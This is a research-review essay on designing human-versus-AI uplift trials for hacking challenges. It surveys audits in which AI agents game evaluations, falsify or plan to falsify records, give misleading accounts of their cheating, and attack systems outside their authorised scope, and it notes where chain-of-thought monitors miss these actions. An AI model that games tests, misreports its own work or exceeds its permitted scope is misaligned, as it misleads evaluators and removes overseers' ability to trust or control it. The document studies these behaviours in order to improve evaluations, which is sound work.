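Human confirmation removes false alarms, but it can't recover shortcuts that the AI reviewers missed. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) recommends that people also check a sample of the records that raised no alarm. According to CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*, that guide includes several lessons from CAISI's work. The guide advises making AI reviewers cite the relevant passage, because they sometimes report things that aren't in the record. It also warns that they can favour text from their own or similar models. If the AI arm uses Claude, an AI reviewer from another company is a safer choice.

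Most uplift trials produce far fewer flags than these tests of AI agents. The earlier example with 60 people in each arm produced 51 flags, and two people can review all of them. AI reviewers would still save time by searching hours of recordings for the moment when each flag first appeared.

All of this assumes nobody has falsified the trace. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that agents that expected their solution path to be checked explored ways of falsifying their records. The recording system in a trial should therefore send its data somewhere neither the participant nor the AI can alter it.

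### Work off the recorded machine

Human participants, unlike AI agents, can look things up on a phone or study the target before the recording starts. One of Lin and colleagues' participants did a good deal of research on the university's network before receiving the recorded machine, and made faster progress as a result. The researchers disclosed this preparation, but their recordings could not include it.

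The web-shop researchers can make the shop reachable only from the supplied machines and switch it on only when the session begins, so that every attack passes through a machine they are recording. Participants could still consult a phone. This matters most in the control arm, where they may secretly use a chatbot. Supervising participants in person is the surest way to prevent this. In a remote trial, researchers can ask about outside help afterwards and promise that an honest answer won't affect payment, though some people will still hide it.

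Leaving participants to record themselves is riskier. In *Human agency in initial human-AI proof formalization workflows* (2026), Lin and colleagues studied people writing computer-checkable mathematical proofs for one week with AI tools and one week without. In both weeks, participants had to record their entire screen, make a separate recording for each problem and report any session they forgot to record. They could black out personal material before handing in the video. The researchers also obtained consent for the recordings, encrypted them and set a date for deleting them. Blacking out material is a reasonable way to protect privacy, but in a hacking trial it could also hide a chatbot or a friend's message. Researchers could reduce the need for it by supplying computers with nothing personal on them.

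### Equal records in both arms

If participants use the AI through the researchers' server, the researchers can record the conversations with little extra work. There is no comparable record for the control arm, so reviewers may be able to reconstruct more paths to the flag in the AI arm.

If reviewers can establish how a flag was obtained more often in one arm than in the other, a trial can report uplift where there is none. Suppose each arm has 60 people and 20 in each perform the injection. Reviewers can establish the path for 19 of the 20 in the AI arm, because the AI conversations fill gaps in the other records, but for only 15 in the control arm. If flags with an unclear path don't count, the trial will report an uplift of nearly seven percentage points.

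The safest approach is to classify flags using only the records available for both arms: the shop's logs and the recordings of participants' machines. This loses little, because if a chatbot supplied the flag from memory, the logs will contain no attack that could have produced it, and the flag will fail the rule anyway. Researchers can read the conversations afterwards to find out whether the chatbot remembered the flag, guessed it or found it online.

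The other checks should also apply equally to both arms. If the researchers ask only the AI arm to repeat attacks, perhaps because they suspect that arm of shortcuts, they will catch more of its shortcuts and understate the uplift. They should ask everyone who submits a flag, or a random sample of the same proportion of solvers from each arm.

### Reviewers who do not know the arm

Dubois and colleagues advise hiding the AI reviewer's verdict and the researchers' expected result from human reviewers. The sample rule for the web-shop trial also requires hiding the participant's arm. A reviewer who believes that chatbot users cut corners may search their records more closely, and one who hopes to find uplift may count doubtful cases in their favor.

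Reviewers can see AI use in the record. The chat window is visible on screen, and scripts from a chatbot often have tidy comments that a hurried person would not write. To hide these signs, a member of staff who takes no part in the review can prepare a file for each flag, containing the requests to the shop, its responses and the moment the flag appeared. The file should leave out names, chat windows and comments in scripts. If the flag first appeared in a chatbot's reply, the file can list the source as "text from outside the shop", the description also used for a friend's message or a website.

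Reviewers may still recognise AI use from the speed or style of an attack. After the reviewers have classified all the flags, the researchers can ask them to guess each participant's arm. If the reviewers guess much better than chance, the blinding has partly failed, and the researchers should report this with the result.

The two reviewers required by that rule should work separately, with the files in random order. Their raw rate of agreement can be flattering when most flags are valid. Suppose they review 50 flags, both accept 38, both reject 6 and they disagree on the other 6. They agree 88% of the time. But 82 of their 100 verdicts are acceptances, so two verdicts drawn at random would differ only about 30% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, one of the measures that Dubois and colleagues recommend, compares the two rates of disagreement:

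α = 1 − 12/30 = 0.60.

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If all six disputed flags belonged to the AI arm, accepting or rejecting them would move the estimated uplift by 10 percentage points. A third reviewer, who also doesn't know which arm each flag came from, can decide them. The researchers should publish the level of agreement for each arm, because it could be low in one arm even if the overall figure is high.

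The reviewers can practise on the traces left by the testers and AI agents who searched the challenge for shortcuts before the trial. If the reviewers disagree about those traces, the researchers still have time to rewrite the rule.

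## How often AI agents take shortcuts when working alone

A participant in the AI arm of a trial may do little hacking themselves. They can give an AI agent the web shop's address, ask it for the flag and come back when it has finished. If the agent found the flag in the database backup and never attacked the login form, the participant will submit a flag obtained by a shortcut they did not choose and may not know about. This cannot happen in the control arm, so researchers need to know roughly how often agents take shortcuts when working alone.

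Four audits of agents on hacking challenges, published between November 2025 and July 2026, report cheating rates from 0.3% to 37.1%, but they don't count the same things.

### Successes and attempts

The lowest rate comes from Hamin and Edelman, who report that models solved the challenge by finding the answer online in 0.3% of Cybench logs. CAISI describes four such cases, three by GPT-5 and one by OpenAI's earlier o3. At least nine other models had none. If four runs make up 0.3%, there were about 1,300 logs in all, and most came from models that never solved a challenge this way. If 11 models had each contributed the same number of logs, GPT-5's rate would have been about 2.5%. CAISI was also searching old logs it had collected for other purposes.

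The Meerkat audit (Stein, Brown and three co-authors, April 2026) covered several benchmarks, but on Cybench it examined only successful runs. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) reports that the audit found 16 of 464 such runs (3.4%) in which an agent had searched for a published solution or overwritten the tests. These 16 runs came from four models.

AISI used an AI monitor to find actions that broke a task's rules or went outside its scope, and counted these attempts whether or not they produced a flag. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that GPT-5.4 made an attempt in 67 of 475 runs (14.1%), GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%, GPT-5.5 in 11.4%, Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1% and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. The OpenAI models mostly searched the internet or attacked systems other than the target, while the Anthropic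 models tended to get around restrictions on the machine they were working on.

AISI treats these rates as lower bounds because its monitor can miss cases. The rates are weak evidence of how many flags the agents captured improperly. AISI's staff also read transcripts before publishing capability results, and to the best of their knowledge no successful cheating remains in those results.

AISI found no clear link between how capable a model is and how often it cheats. The differences between the OpenAI models could be due to chance. With 475 runs, GPT-5.4's rate has a margin of error of about three percentage points. The margin is wider if agents tend to cheat on the same few tasks.

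Kouremetis and colleagues at the security company Dreadnode reported the highest rates. They tested 22 models from seven developers on the 23 Cybench challenges of medium difficulty, using three prompts. Each model attempted each challenge once with each prompt, for a total of 1,518 runs. In each run, the model had up to 30 minutes, a command line, and tools for searching and reading the web. The researchers excluded 23 runs by one model, Grok 4.20, because it had mostly stopped without doing anything. An AI judge read every record, and a program searched the records for suspicious commands and web searches. The judge then reconsidered the cases where the two disagreed, and a person decided any cases still unresolved.

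Under a baseline prompt that did not mention cheating, the agents captured 210 flags in 506 runs, a pass rate of 41.5%. They cheated in 78 of those successful runs (37.1%), and counting only the other 132 lowers the pass rate to 26.1%. The difference was much larger for some models, such as GPT-5.4, which captured ten flags but only two without cheating. DeepSeek-R1-0528, the only model that never cheated, captured no flags under this prompt.

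### The same rates with the same denominator

The 37.1% is a share of successful runs, while CAISI's 0.3% is a share of all runs. Multiplying the share of successful runs by the pass rate converts one into the other:

37.1% × 41.5% = 15.4% of all runs.

Dividing 78 by 506 gives the same answer. The table puts each audit's figures under the measure they belong to.

| Audit | Runs with an attempt | Runs with a flag and cheating | Successful runs with cheating |
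|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, Cybench | No overall rate | 0.3% | No rate |
| Meerkat, Cybench | No rate | No rate | 3.4% |
| AISI, its own tasks | 7.8% to 14.1% | No rate | No rate |
| Kouremetis and colleagues, baseline prompt | 33.0% | 15.4% | 37.1% |
| The same, standard warning | 18.6% | 6.2% | 14.7% |
| The same, severe warning | 8.5% | 2.2% | 5.9% |

Within each column, the baseline rate is about 50 times CAISI's, 11 times Meerkat's, and two to four times AISI's. The choice of denominator therefore accounts for only a small part of the difference between the rates.

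How each study defines cheating explains more of the difference. Kouremetis and colleagues count a web search that names the competition and the challenge as cheating, even if it returns nothing, and count any flag captured in that run as a cheated pass. CAISI counted a run as cheating only if an answer found online led to the solve. The broader definition covers quite different conduct. In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.6 spent more than 200 messages making real attempts to hack a website, then read a published solution and used the trick it had missed against the target. In another, Claude Opus 4.8 downloaded a published solution that contained the flag itself. Both runs count as cheated passes, although only the first agent attacked a target successfully.

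The definition is narrow in other respects. It excludes guessing, which CAISI counts as an attempt to cheat, and has no category for flags that a model remembers from training.

An agent that cheats may also have been able to solve the challenge honestly. Under the severe warning, the same models captured 174 flags without cheating, 42 more than under the baseline prompt. If their ability was the same in both conditions, they could have honestly captured about half of the 78 flags they got by cheating. On one web challenge, all six successful runs under the baseline prompt involved cheating, but only one of the six under the severe warning did. The baseline rate of 26.1% without cheating therefore underestimates what these models can do, and the 34.4% under the severe warning is probably closer.

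The cheating rate also depends heavily on the choice of challenges. Five of the 23 challenges accounted for 40 of the 78 cheated passes, and no agent solved any of those five honestly under the baseline prompt. Without them, the share of successful runs with cheating falls from 37.1% to 22.4%. On another challenge, none of the 14 successful runs involved cheating. CAISI's own rates also differ widely, at 4.8% on its internal version of CVE-Bench and 0.3% on Cybench.

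These were also old, public challenges from competitions held between 2022 and 2024, and their solutions were easy to find online. Of the 167 baseline runs that involved cheating, 161 included web searches. A trial with a new challenge and a random flag should produce far fewer successes of this kind, because no solution would be online. Agents may search anyway, which would slow the AI arm somewhat.

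The audits gave agents different kinds of internet access. CAISI's agents had no search tool to make looking for answers easy, and they reached published solutions through the command line or short programs. Kouremetis and colleagues gave their agents tools for searching the web and opening pages, and did not tell them which searches were off limits. They suggest that other evaluators' default instructions may already have suppressed some cheating.

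Three models appear in both their study and AISI's, which allows a rough check of that idea. The table gives the share of runs with an attempt.

| Model | AISI | Baseline prompt | Standard warning | Severe warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% | 56.5% | 30.4% | 8.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% | 21.7% | 8.7% | 4.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% | 43.5% | 21.7% | 4.3% |

AISI's tasks state their rules, and its shortcut rates are much closer to Dreadnode's rates under the two warnings than to Dreadnode's baseline. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ and each Dreadnode figure comes from 23 runs. Still, most of the apparent conflict between the two studies disappears when the agents in both know the rules.

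CAISI's rate is probably low partly because it tested older models, the newest of which was GPT-5. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) planted shortcuts in tasks such as locating a photograph or designing a protein, and compared older and newer models on the same examples. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro found fewer of the shortcuts than GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash did, and cheated less often after finding one.

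That seems to conflict with AISI's finding of no trend. Kouremetis and colleagues also saw no systematic relationship between how many challenges a model solved honestly and how often it cheated. But both comparisons are mainly among models from 2026. AISI thinks the details of training matter more than capability alone, and training also changes between generations.

### Telling agents not to cheat

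The standard warning in the Dreadnode study told agents to solve the challenge by exploiting the actual vulnerability, not by searching for the solution online or reading the flag from the surrounding test system. The severe warning listed the forbidden actions in more detail, said that the evaluation was monitored, and threatened automatic failure.

Both warnings reduced cheating. The share of runs with an attempt to cheat fell from 33.0% under the baseline prompt to 18.6% under the milder warning and 8.5% under the severe one, and the number of cheated passes fell from 78 to 30 to 11. Claude Opus 4.8 cheated in 65.2% of its runs under the baseline prompt, the most of any model, and in none under the severe warning. Honest solves increased, perhaps because agents that would have looked up the answer kept working on the challenge. The severe warning changed several things at once, so it's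 unclear whether the threat or the longer list of forbidden actions caused the drop.

A prompt doesn't always need a threat to reduce cheating. When Phan and colleagues added just "Don't cheat!" to their prompts, GPT-6 Astra's average cheating score fell from 47.4% to 2.8%, and Claude Fable 5.1's fell from 46.0% to 13.1%. Gemini 3.8 Flash's score fell only from 74.9% to 58.9%, and when they instead told Gemini to do its own work, its score rose to 79.6%.

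Some models in the Dreadnode study cheated more when warned. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, Kouremetis (2026) writes that four models showed "backfire effects". The paper is rightly more cautious. Gemini 3 Flash attempted to cheat on 7 of the 23 challenges under the baseline prompt, 16 under the standard warning and none under the severe one. Its sessions under the standard warning were unusually long, and the increase is no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The other increases were only one or two cheated passes. Each model attempted each challenge only once per prompt, and Kouremetis and colleagues estimate that two runs of the same model can differ by about four challenges out of 23 by chance. The overall fall in cheating across 22 models is much too large to be chance.

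Warnings worked better against web searches than against probing the test system. Runs with web cheating fell from 161 under the baseline prompt to 25 under the severe warning, while runs with probing rose from 15 to 20. Seven models probed the system only when given the severe warning. Some agents may have switched to another shortcut when the first was ruled out, though the numbers are small. Grok 4.20 barely responded to the severe warning and still attempted to cheat in 43.5% of its runs.

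An agent can also follow a warning for a while and then ignore it. Under the severe warning, Qwen 3.6 Plus found a published solution after about 145 messages of honest attempts, wrote that it should not read it, and kept working. About 80 messages later, still stuck, it opened a solution and used it to get the flag. A participant who checked only the first half of the run would have seen the agent following the warning.

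Researchers can put a warning in the AI system's standing instructions so that it applies to every participant in the AI arm. Participants can't be relied on to add one themselves, because many won't think of it. But the trial then tests a slightly more restrained agent than the public can use. A narrow warning about published solutions and the trial's own equipment should do little harm, since neither would help against a real shop. A ban on reading exposed files would be harder to justify, because a real intruder would read them.

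### Asking agents what they did

A cautious participant might ask the agent how it got the flag before submitting it. AISI tried something similar, asking models whether they had done anything suspicious or prohibited. The models did not consistently acknowledge their attempts to cheat, and they called the conduct wrong less than half the time. They often described the action accurately but said it was allowed.

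AISI acknowledges that some of these answers may reflect a real misunderstanding of the rules. This makes little difference to a trial, because a participant who is told that the agent "recovered the flag from a configuration file" needs to know a fair amount about the challenge to recognise a shortcut, and novices are the least likely to know it.

The reasoning that models write while they work isn't a reliable guide to whether they cheated either. According to The Decoder, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning for the action in 87% of the cases where it cheated, and GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning showed no sign of cheating in 40% of its cases. Opus 4.7's figure is high partly because the model decides at each step how much reasoning to write, and often writes none. AISI left GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 out of this analysis because it lacked full access to their reasoning.

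Even candid reasoning may not predict what an agent does next. AISI saw models consider whether an action would be cheating and then take it. In an example from Phan and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 had to design a protein for an assessment of its own abilities. After seven rejected designs, the agent found a colleague's submission, wrote that it should not look at it, and opened the file with its next command.

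In the same study, agents cheated in 74.6% of the runs in which they said they suspected a test, and in 62.3% of the other runs. The two groups of runs may differ in other ways, since an obvious trap is both more suspicious and easier to use. But it would be unwise to assume that an agent behaves well because it suspects a test.

### Newer models

Audits from autumn 2026 cover more recent models, but on other kinds of work. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) examined 3,810 successful runs, mostly on programming and office-style tasks. They counted a violation only where they could tell from the record that the agent had knowingly exploited the test. On SWE-Bench Pro, in which agents repair faults in real software, the violation rate rose from 24% of tasks for Claude Opus 4.7 to 73% for Claude Fable 5, then fell to 11% for Fable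 5.1. Among OpenAI's models, the rate was 2% for GPT-5.1, 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0% for GPT-6 Astra. The usual shortcut was to read the correct repair in the software's version history.

Counting only successful runs can make a model look better when it stops cheating and fails instead. Fable 5.1 passed 13 fewer of these tasks than Fable 5, and Fable 5 had cheated on 12 of those. Luo and colleagues therefore compared the two on the 36 tasks that both had passed. Fable 5 still cheated on 66.7% of them, and Fable 5.1 on 11.1%, so counting only successful runs does not explain most of the fall. The fall may not be entirely due to the models, however, because the runs also differed in their access to the network and to version histories.

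*CheatBench* gives similar results for the same kind of shortcut. GPT-6 Astra never looked for the existing repair in its software tasks, and Fable 5.1 did so in 10% of them. Both models cheated often on other tasks. GPT-6 Astra broke the rules in all of its timed interviews, which involved arithmetic puzzles and prohibited computing with code. Fable 5.1 read a competitor's work in all of its office tasks. The nine agents' average scores across all ten categories ranged from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok 4.7, with GPT-6 Astra at 47% and Fable 5.1 at 46%. None of the categories is hacking, and Phan and colleagues had planted most of the shortcuts, so these scores can't be used to estimate how often agents take shortcuts in a CTF trial. The results do show that a model can avoid one shortcut almost completely and still take others whenever they are available.

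The software around a model and the wording of the task also greatly affect how often it takes shortcuts. Muse Spark 1.3 cheated in 41.6% of cases on average with its developer's own agent software and 96.6% with a general-purpose alternative. In a chess test, GPT-6 Astra consulted a forbidden chess engine in 90% of games when prompted to beat the best chess programs, which it could not do by its own play. When Phan and colleagues reworded that request to ask about its ability against other players, the rate fell to 15%. Each figure comes from only 20 games, but the difference is large. The model that tried to get into AISI's own systems was also working on an impossible task.

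AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, when asked only to complete a hacking evaluation, attacked systems outside the evaluation's scope more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5 did. Another AI simulated the whole environment, so no real system was at risk. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally block such activity. The same model had no confirmed violations on SWE-Bench Pro.

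Researchers planning a trial can't safely use the shortcut rate from any of these studies as an estimate for their own. They can get a better estimate from the agent runs they already need for finding shortcuts in their challenges, provided those runs use the model, software and instructions that participants will have. The prompts should be like a novice's, such as a simple request to find the flag, because an expert's prompt may steer the agent towards the intended path.

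## Whether people with AI assistance take more shortcuts

Researchers can run an agent on the web shop before a trial to get an idea of how often it will open the database backup, but people may use the same agent differently, for instance by stopping it or steering it towards the login form. People in the control arm can find the backup too. If the arms are the same size and equal numbers in each get their flag from the backup, the difference in captured flags still equals the difference in injections. The uplift estimate is wrong when AI access changes how many people take shortcuts, and there is little direct evidence on whether it does.

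### What would settle the question

An ideal study would randomly assign people to work with or without AI, give both groups the same tasks, keep equally complete records of their work, and classify every flag by how it was captured. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI may already be more or less inclined to take shortcuts.

The researchers would also have to choose between comparing how many people took shortcuts and comparing what share of captured flags came from shortcuts. Suppose each arm has 60 people. In the AI arm, 40 capture the flag, 6 of them by a shortcut. In the control arm, 20 capture it, 5 of them by a shortcut. More people took shortcuts with AI, but shortcuts produced a smaller share of the AI arm's flags (15%, against 25% in the control arm). The number of people is the better measure, because it is what distorts the uplift estimate. It also compares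 the full randomised arms, whereas the share compares only the people who captured flags, and those groups may differ in skill if AI helps weaker participants succeed.

A convincing answer would take a large trial. If 10% of the control arm and 20% of the AI arm took shortcuts, researchers would need about 200 people in each arm for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. With 60 in each arm, the margin of error on that ten-point difference would be about 13 points.

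### Trials and competitions that counted solves

The RAND trial for AISI used random assignment and gave both arms the same tasks. Aguirre and colleagues ran it between September 2025 and January 2026, and the AI arm had access to chatbots such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. RAND's summary reports completion, speed and chatbot refusals, but does not break down the results by solution path.

A few shortcuts could substantially change the trial's estimate of 18 percentage points of uplift among novices on the easiest attack chain. If novices made up half of the 157 participants, each arm had about 39 of them, and 18 points corresponds to about seven people. The summary contains no evidence that those seven took shortcuts, but a completion rate can't rule it out.

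The harder chains are more informative, because almost nobody finished them with or without AI. A shortcut to the end of a chain would have counted as a completion, so very few people in either arm can have found one. Participants may still have used shortcuts on the first questions, where novices gained most from AI. Aguirre and colleagues think AI gave novices some mixture of basic skills and motivation to continue. If some of those questions had short factual answers, part of the gain could also have come from the chatbot suggesting more guesses.

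RAND's re-test had no human arms. Sperisen and colleagues gave the challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and a person stepped in only when a process hung. Their summary describes one solution path, an unplanned one in which a model built on a different model's earlier progress. It does not establish whether the other solutions followed the planned chains. The agent needed less than an hour per challenge, so a trial today would probably produce many more completions than the 2025 one did. If the agent tends to take a particular shortcut, that shortcut could account for a large part of the AI arm's score in such a trial.

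Two studies of competitions recorded how people worked with AI but had no group without it. All 41 people studied in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, which covers a university competition, had an AI assistant. In the competition described in *AI In Cybersecurity Education*, organisers reviewed the logs for every flag and gave no points for a correct flag if the logs lacked supporting steps. But every team had to use AI, so even a full count of rejected flags would not show whether people without AI would have had fewer.

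In Hack The Box's November 2025 competition, NeuroGrid, 120 teams used AI agents and 958 did not, according to SecurityBrief's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026). All of them had three days to attempt the same 36 challenges. Help Net Security reports that the AI teams solved challenges at 3.2 times the rate of the others overall, and at 1.69 times the rate among the top 5% of teams. Hack The Box's own account, *Stop hiring like it's 2025*, reports how many challenges teams solved and how fast, but not how they solved them. The gap may be narrower among the best teams because AI let weaker teams carry out attacks they couldn't have managed alone, or because it found shortcuts for them.

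The teams also chose whether to use AI. At the company's 2026 competition, 17 of the top 25 teams had an agent, although agents made up 2.7% of all accounts. If teams with and without AI differed in how often they took shortcuts, the difference could easily come from the teams rather than the AI.

### A randomised comparison of penetration testers

The closest evidence comes from a task without flags. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recruited 40 people with penetration testing experience and matched them by experience into 20 pairs. They randomly chose one person in each pair to get access to Claude Code, running on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The other person could not use any language model.

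Each participant had eight hours and their own copy of the same simulated company network. Part of the network faced the public, while the office, operations and core networks sat behind a firewall. Participants received one starting address and were told which systems they were authorised to attack. They had to discover everything else themselves, decide what was worth attacking and write a report on the weaknesses they found.

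The researchers split the reports into separate findings and checked each against the evidence of what the participant had done. Reviewers rejected 25.5% of the AI arm's 411 candidate findings, leaving 306, and about 19% of the control arm's 139, leaving 112. The check reduced the AI arm's lead only slightly, from 3.0 to 2.7 times as many findings as the control arm, and the difference between the rejection rates could be due to chance.

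This is the closest any of these studies comes to comparing a raw flag count with a path-verified count. However, the reviewers rejected findings that the evidence did not support or that merely extended another result. They were not looking for shortcuts. In one case, the AI described a suspected flaw in a password-reset page as an account takeover, although nobody had reset a password or logged in. That claim would have scored nothing in a trial with flags, because it produced no string to submit. Requiring a flag protects against exaggerated reports like this one, but a shortcut can still produce a correct flag.

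The AI arm did much better overall. Scores weighted each finding by its seriousness, and the participant with AI scored higher in 18 of the 20 pairs, although the highest individual score came from someone without AI. Thirteen people in the AI arm had findings inside the internal networks, compared with three in the control arm.

### Overreach in the two arms

Yu and colleagues also counted how often participants overreached. They recorded one instance for each operation against a machine outside the authorised scope and one for each scan of a forbidden block of addresses. Fifteen of the 20 people in the AI arm overreached at least once, compared with 2 of the 20 in the control arm.

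The reported p-value of 0.00098 comes from McNemar's exact test, which is made for matched pairs. The test excludes pairs in which both people overreached or neither did, because those pairs don't show which arm overreaches more. If AI access made no difference, each remaining pair would be equally likely to go either way. The totals of 15 and 2 allow only three ways of dividing the pairs.

| Both overreached | Only the person with AI | Only the person without AI | Neither | p-value |
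|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13 | 0 | 5 | 0.00024 |
| 1 | 14 | 1 | 4 | 0.00098 |
| 0 | 15 | 2 | 3 | 0.0023 |

Only the middle row matches the reported value. There, 15 pairs differ, and in 14 of them the person with AI was the one who overreached. Fifteen coin tosses can come out in 2¹⁵ = 32,768 ways. One of these has no pair going against the trend, and 15 have exactly one. Doubling the total to allow for an equally uneven split in the other direction gives

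p = 2 × (1 + 15) / 32,768 = 0.00098.

The gap in the number of actions is even larger, at 505 in the AI arm and 8 in the control arm. But four people in the AI arm took between 85 and 133 actions each, or 87.1% of that arm's total, so the 63-to-1 ratio mostly reflects their behavior. When Yu and colleagues excluded these four and their partners, more people still overreached with AI (11 of 16) than without it (2 of 16). In the 11 remaining pairs where only one person overreached, that person had AI in 10 (p ≈ 0.012).

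### From overreach to shortcuts

There were no flags to capture, so none of this overreach led to one. Scanning a forbidden block of addresses may gain the participant nothing. Most shortcuts in the web shop stay within the rules on scope. Someone who opens the backup is still on the shop's own website, and someone who guesses the flag needs only the scoring page.

The two overlap when a flag is exposed on equipment that participants aren't supposed to attack. In one test of agents working alone, for example, an agent found its flag in the database of running agents. If AI access makes people more likely to go out of scope, more of them will find flags exposed in this way. In a trial whose network has no such flags, the same behaviour would break the rules without increasing the number of flags captured.

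Agents also do more in an hour than people, which could explain much of the difference. Suppose everyone has the same small chance of overreaching with each action. In the control arm, 10% of people overreached at least once, so 90% never did. Someone who takes 13 times as many actions would then have a chance of about 0.9¹³, or 25%, of never overreaching. The chance of overreaching at least once would be about 75%, which matches the share Yu and colleagues found in the AI arm, even if AI made no single action riskier.

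Real actions are not independent, and there is no count of actions in the control arm to test this against. The AI arm's logs contain 106,593 records, or about 5,300 per person, but one record is not necessarily one action against the network. A factor of 13 is plausible. Extra shortcuts add to the AI arm's score whether they come from carelessness or from more activity, but the cause matters for prevention. If activity is the cause, even a well-behaved agent will eventually try most of the routes it can reach, so researchers would do better to close the unintended routes than to add warnings.

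Getting further into the network may also have given the AI arm more opportunities to overreach. People who broke into the internal networks could see systems that others never reached, some of them out of scope. This can't be the whole explanation, because 15 people in the AI arm overreached and only 13 had findings in the internal networks. In one run without a participant, the agent also made 73 overreach attempts and had no internal findings.

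The records were also unequal, because Yu and colleagues identified overreach from screen recordings and AI logs, and only the AI arm had AI logs. A command that an agent ran in the background, or that scrolled past too quickly to read, would still be in the log, while a reviewer watching eight hours of video could miss a similar command typed by a person. However, the reviewers would have had to miss a great deal to explain the result. If they had missed half of the people who overreached in the control arm, the true number there would be 4 of 20, and the p-value would still be at most 0.013, whichever pairs the two missing people belonged to. The comparison of 505 actions with 8 is more vulnerable, since some people in the control arm may have made far more attempts than the reviewers noticed. A log of all traffic on the target network would have covered both arms equally.

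The individual cases are more relevant to shortcuts than the totals because they show how little control some participants had over the agent. One participant asked it to test connections to two authorised networks. The agent discovered another network that was out of scope and tested it too, without further instruction. In another session, the agent included an out-of-scope network in a list of options, and the participant picked it. The agent later recognised that the network was not in the original scope but carried on, citing the participant's choice as permission. A third participant explicitly prohibited out-of-scope targets that the agent had identified, and the agent did not carry out the proposed attacks.

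An agent could likewise open the web shop's backup unprompted, or it could list "check the public folder for backups" among its suggestions and wait for a participant to agree. Many participants would agree, and they might be right to, since nobody has told them that the file won't count.

The participants in this study tried to keep control of the agent, and 243 of their 1,131 interventions set limits on what it was doing or stopped it. Yet 15 of the 20 still overreached, even though they had penetration-testing experience and knew why scope matters. Novices in an uplift trial would probably catch less overreach. Yu and colleagues paid everyone the same amount for completing the study, whereas a trial that pays for each flag would give people both with and without AI more reason to submit whatever string they find.

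Yu and colleagues also surveyed 167 people, most of them in mainland China, about their use of AI in penetration testing. Among those who mainly gave the AI a goal and let it plan the work, 43.3% named straying outside scope or safety limits as one of their most frequent problems. The figure was between 5.6% and 25.9% among people who kept more of the decisions for themselves. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because respondents chose their own way of working and could name only two problems, but it fits the idea that the risk grows as people hand over more work.

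The study is good evidence that people supervising an agent let through actions they should have stopped. This makes it plausible that an AI arm would have more shortcuts, but the study can't be used to estimate how many more.

### Getting stuck

Whether AI raises or lowers the number of shortcuts depends on how many people need one. Suppose everyone in the web shop tries the injection first, and those who fail start looking for another way to the flag. Then

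shortcut flags = people who get stuck × share of them who find and use a shortcut.

AI could reduce the number of people who get stuck by making the injection feasible, and increase the share of stuck people who take a shortcut by helping them look elsewhere. Suppose that in a control arm of 60, 20 people perform the injection and 40 get stuck, and a quarter of those 40 find the backup, which gives 10 shortcut flags. In an AI arm of 60, suppose 40 perform the injection and 20 get stuck, and 40% of those 20 find the backup, which gives 8. People in the AI arm take fewer shortcuts in total, even though each person who gets stuck is more likely to take one. Because AI halves the number of people who get stuck in this example, it would have to double their chance of taking a shortcut, to 50%, to keep the total the same.

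There is good evidence that AI can make real attacks feasible. In Yu and colleagues' experiment, it raised the number of people who got into the internal networks from 3 to 13. The older chatbots in the RAND trial made much less difference on the hard chains, where nearly everyone got stuck with or without them. AI should therefore reduce shortcuts most on challenges it makes feasible, and increase them on challenges that stay too hard even with its help.

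The calculation assumes that people turn to shortcuts only after failing. But an agent may open an exposed file early because listing files is a normal first step. It would then take the shortcut on a challenge it could easily have solved, and making the injection easier would not prevent this.

### Volume, persistence and delegation

People with AI assistance may be more likely to find and use shortcuts, partly because they try more things. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner and Wachter, 2026) followed one student with no hacking experience, also one of the two researchers, who used an AI agent on five challenges from an Austrian competition. The student made more attempts on every challenge than surveyed competitors did on average, such as 19 against 4.4 on one and 20 against 2.3 on another. Each attempt also took less time on average. An attempt could be a failed exploit,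 a test of an idea or a possible flag, so making more of them could give a person more chances to find an exposed file or make a lucky guess.

The comparison is weak evidence because it sets one student against competitors who reported their own figures. Most of the competitors also had some experience of using AI in their work, so they were not an unassisted control group. The student failed to solve the challenge that took 20 attempts, so many attempts don't necessarily produce a flag by any path, intended or unintended.

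Persistence could lead people to a real attack or to a shortcut. In Yu and colleagues' experiment, the agent told one participant that it had exhausted the available attacks. The participant told it to keep exploring, and it found another real attack that reached the internal networks. Another participant accepted a similar assessment and stopped. On a challenge where no real attack is within reach, persistence could only lead to a shortcut or to nothing. If AI keeps people motivated, as Aguirre and colleagues suggest it did for novices, people in the control arm may give up before they find the backup, while people in the AI arm are still looking.

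Participants who delegate work to an AI may not examine what it does for them. Before the university competition with the 41 participants, 80% expected to work with the AI by trial and error. In practice, the most common approach was to paste in the whole challenge with an instruction such as "solve this". When the AI suggested a command, participants usually ran it and pasted the output back, with a median gap of 23 seconds. They rejected fewer than 1% of the suggested commands. A novice is unlikely to work out in 23 seconds whether a command attacks the target or reads a file the designer forgot to remove.

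Some participants asked the AI to "give the flag". People on the weakest teams often submitted the same challenge to it repeatedly, hoping for a better answer, which the researchers call "answer shopping". This worked 13% of the time, while novices overall succeeded 27% of the time. It does not look like an effective way to get a flag, though the people who used it may have been working on harder challenges. The challenges were also new, so the AI could not have memorized their solutions. Asking for the flag might succeed much more often on an old public challenge.

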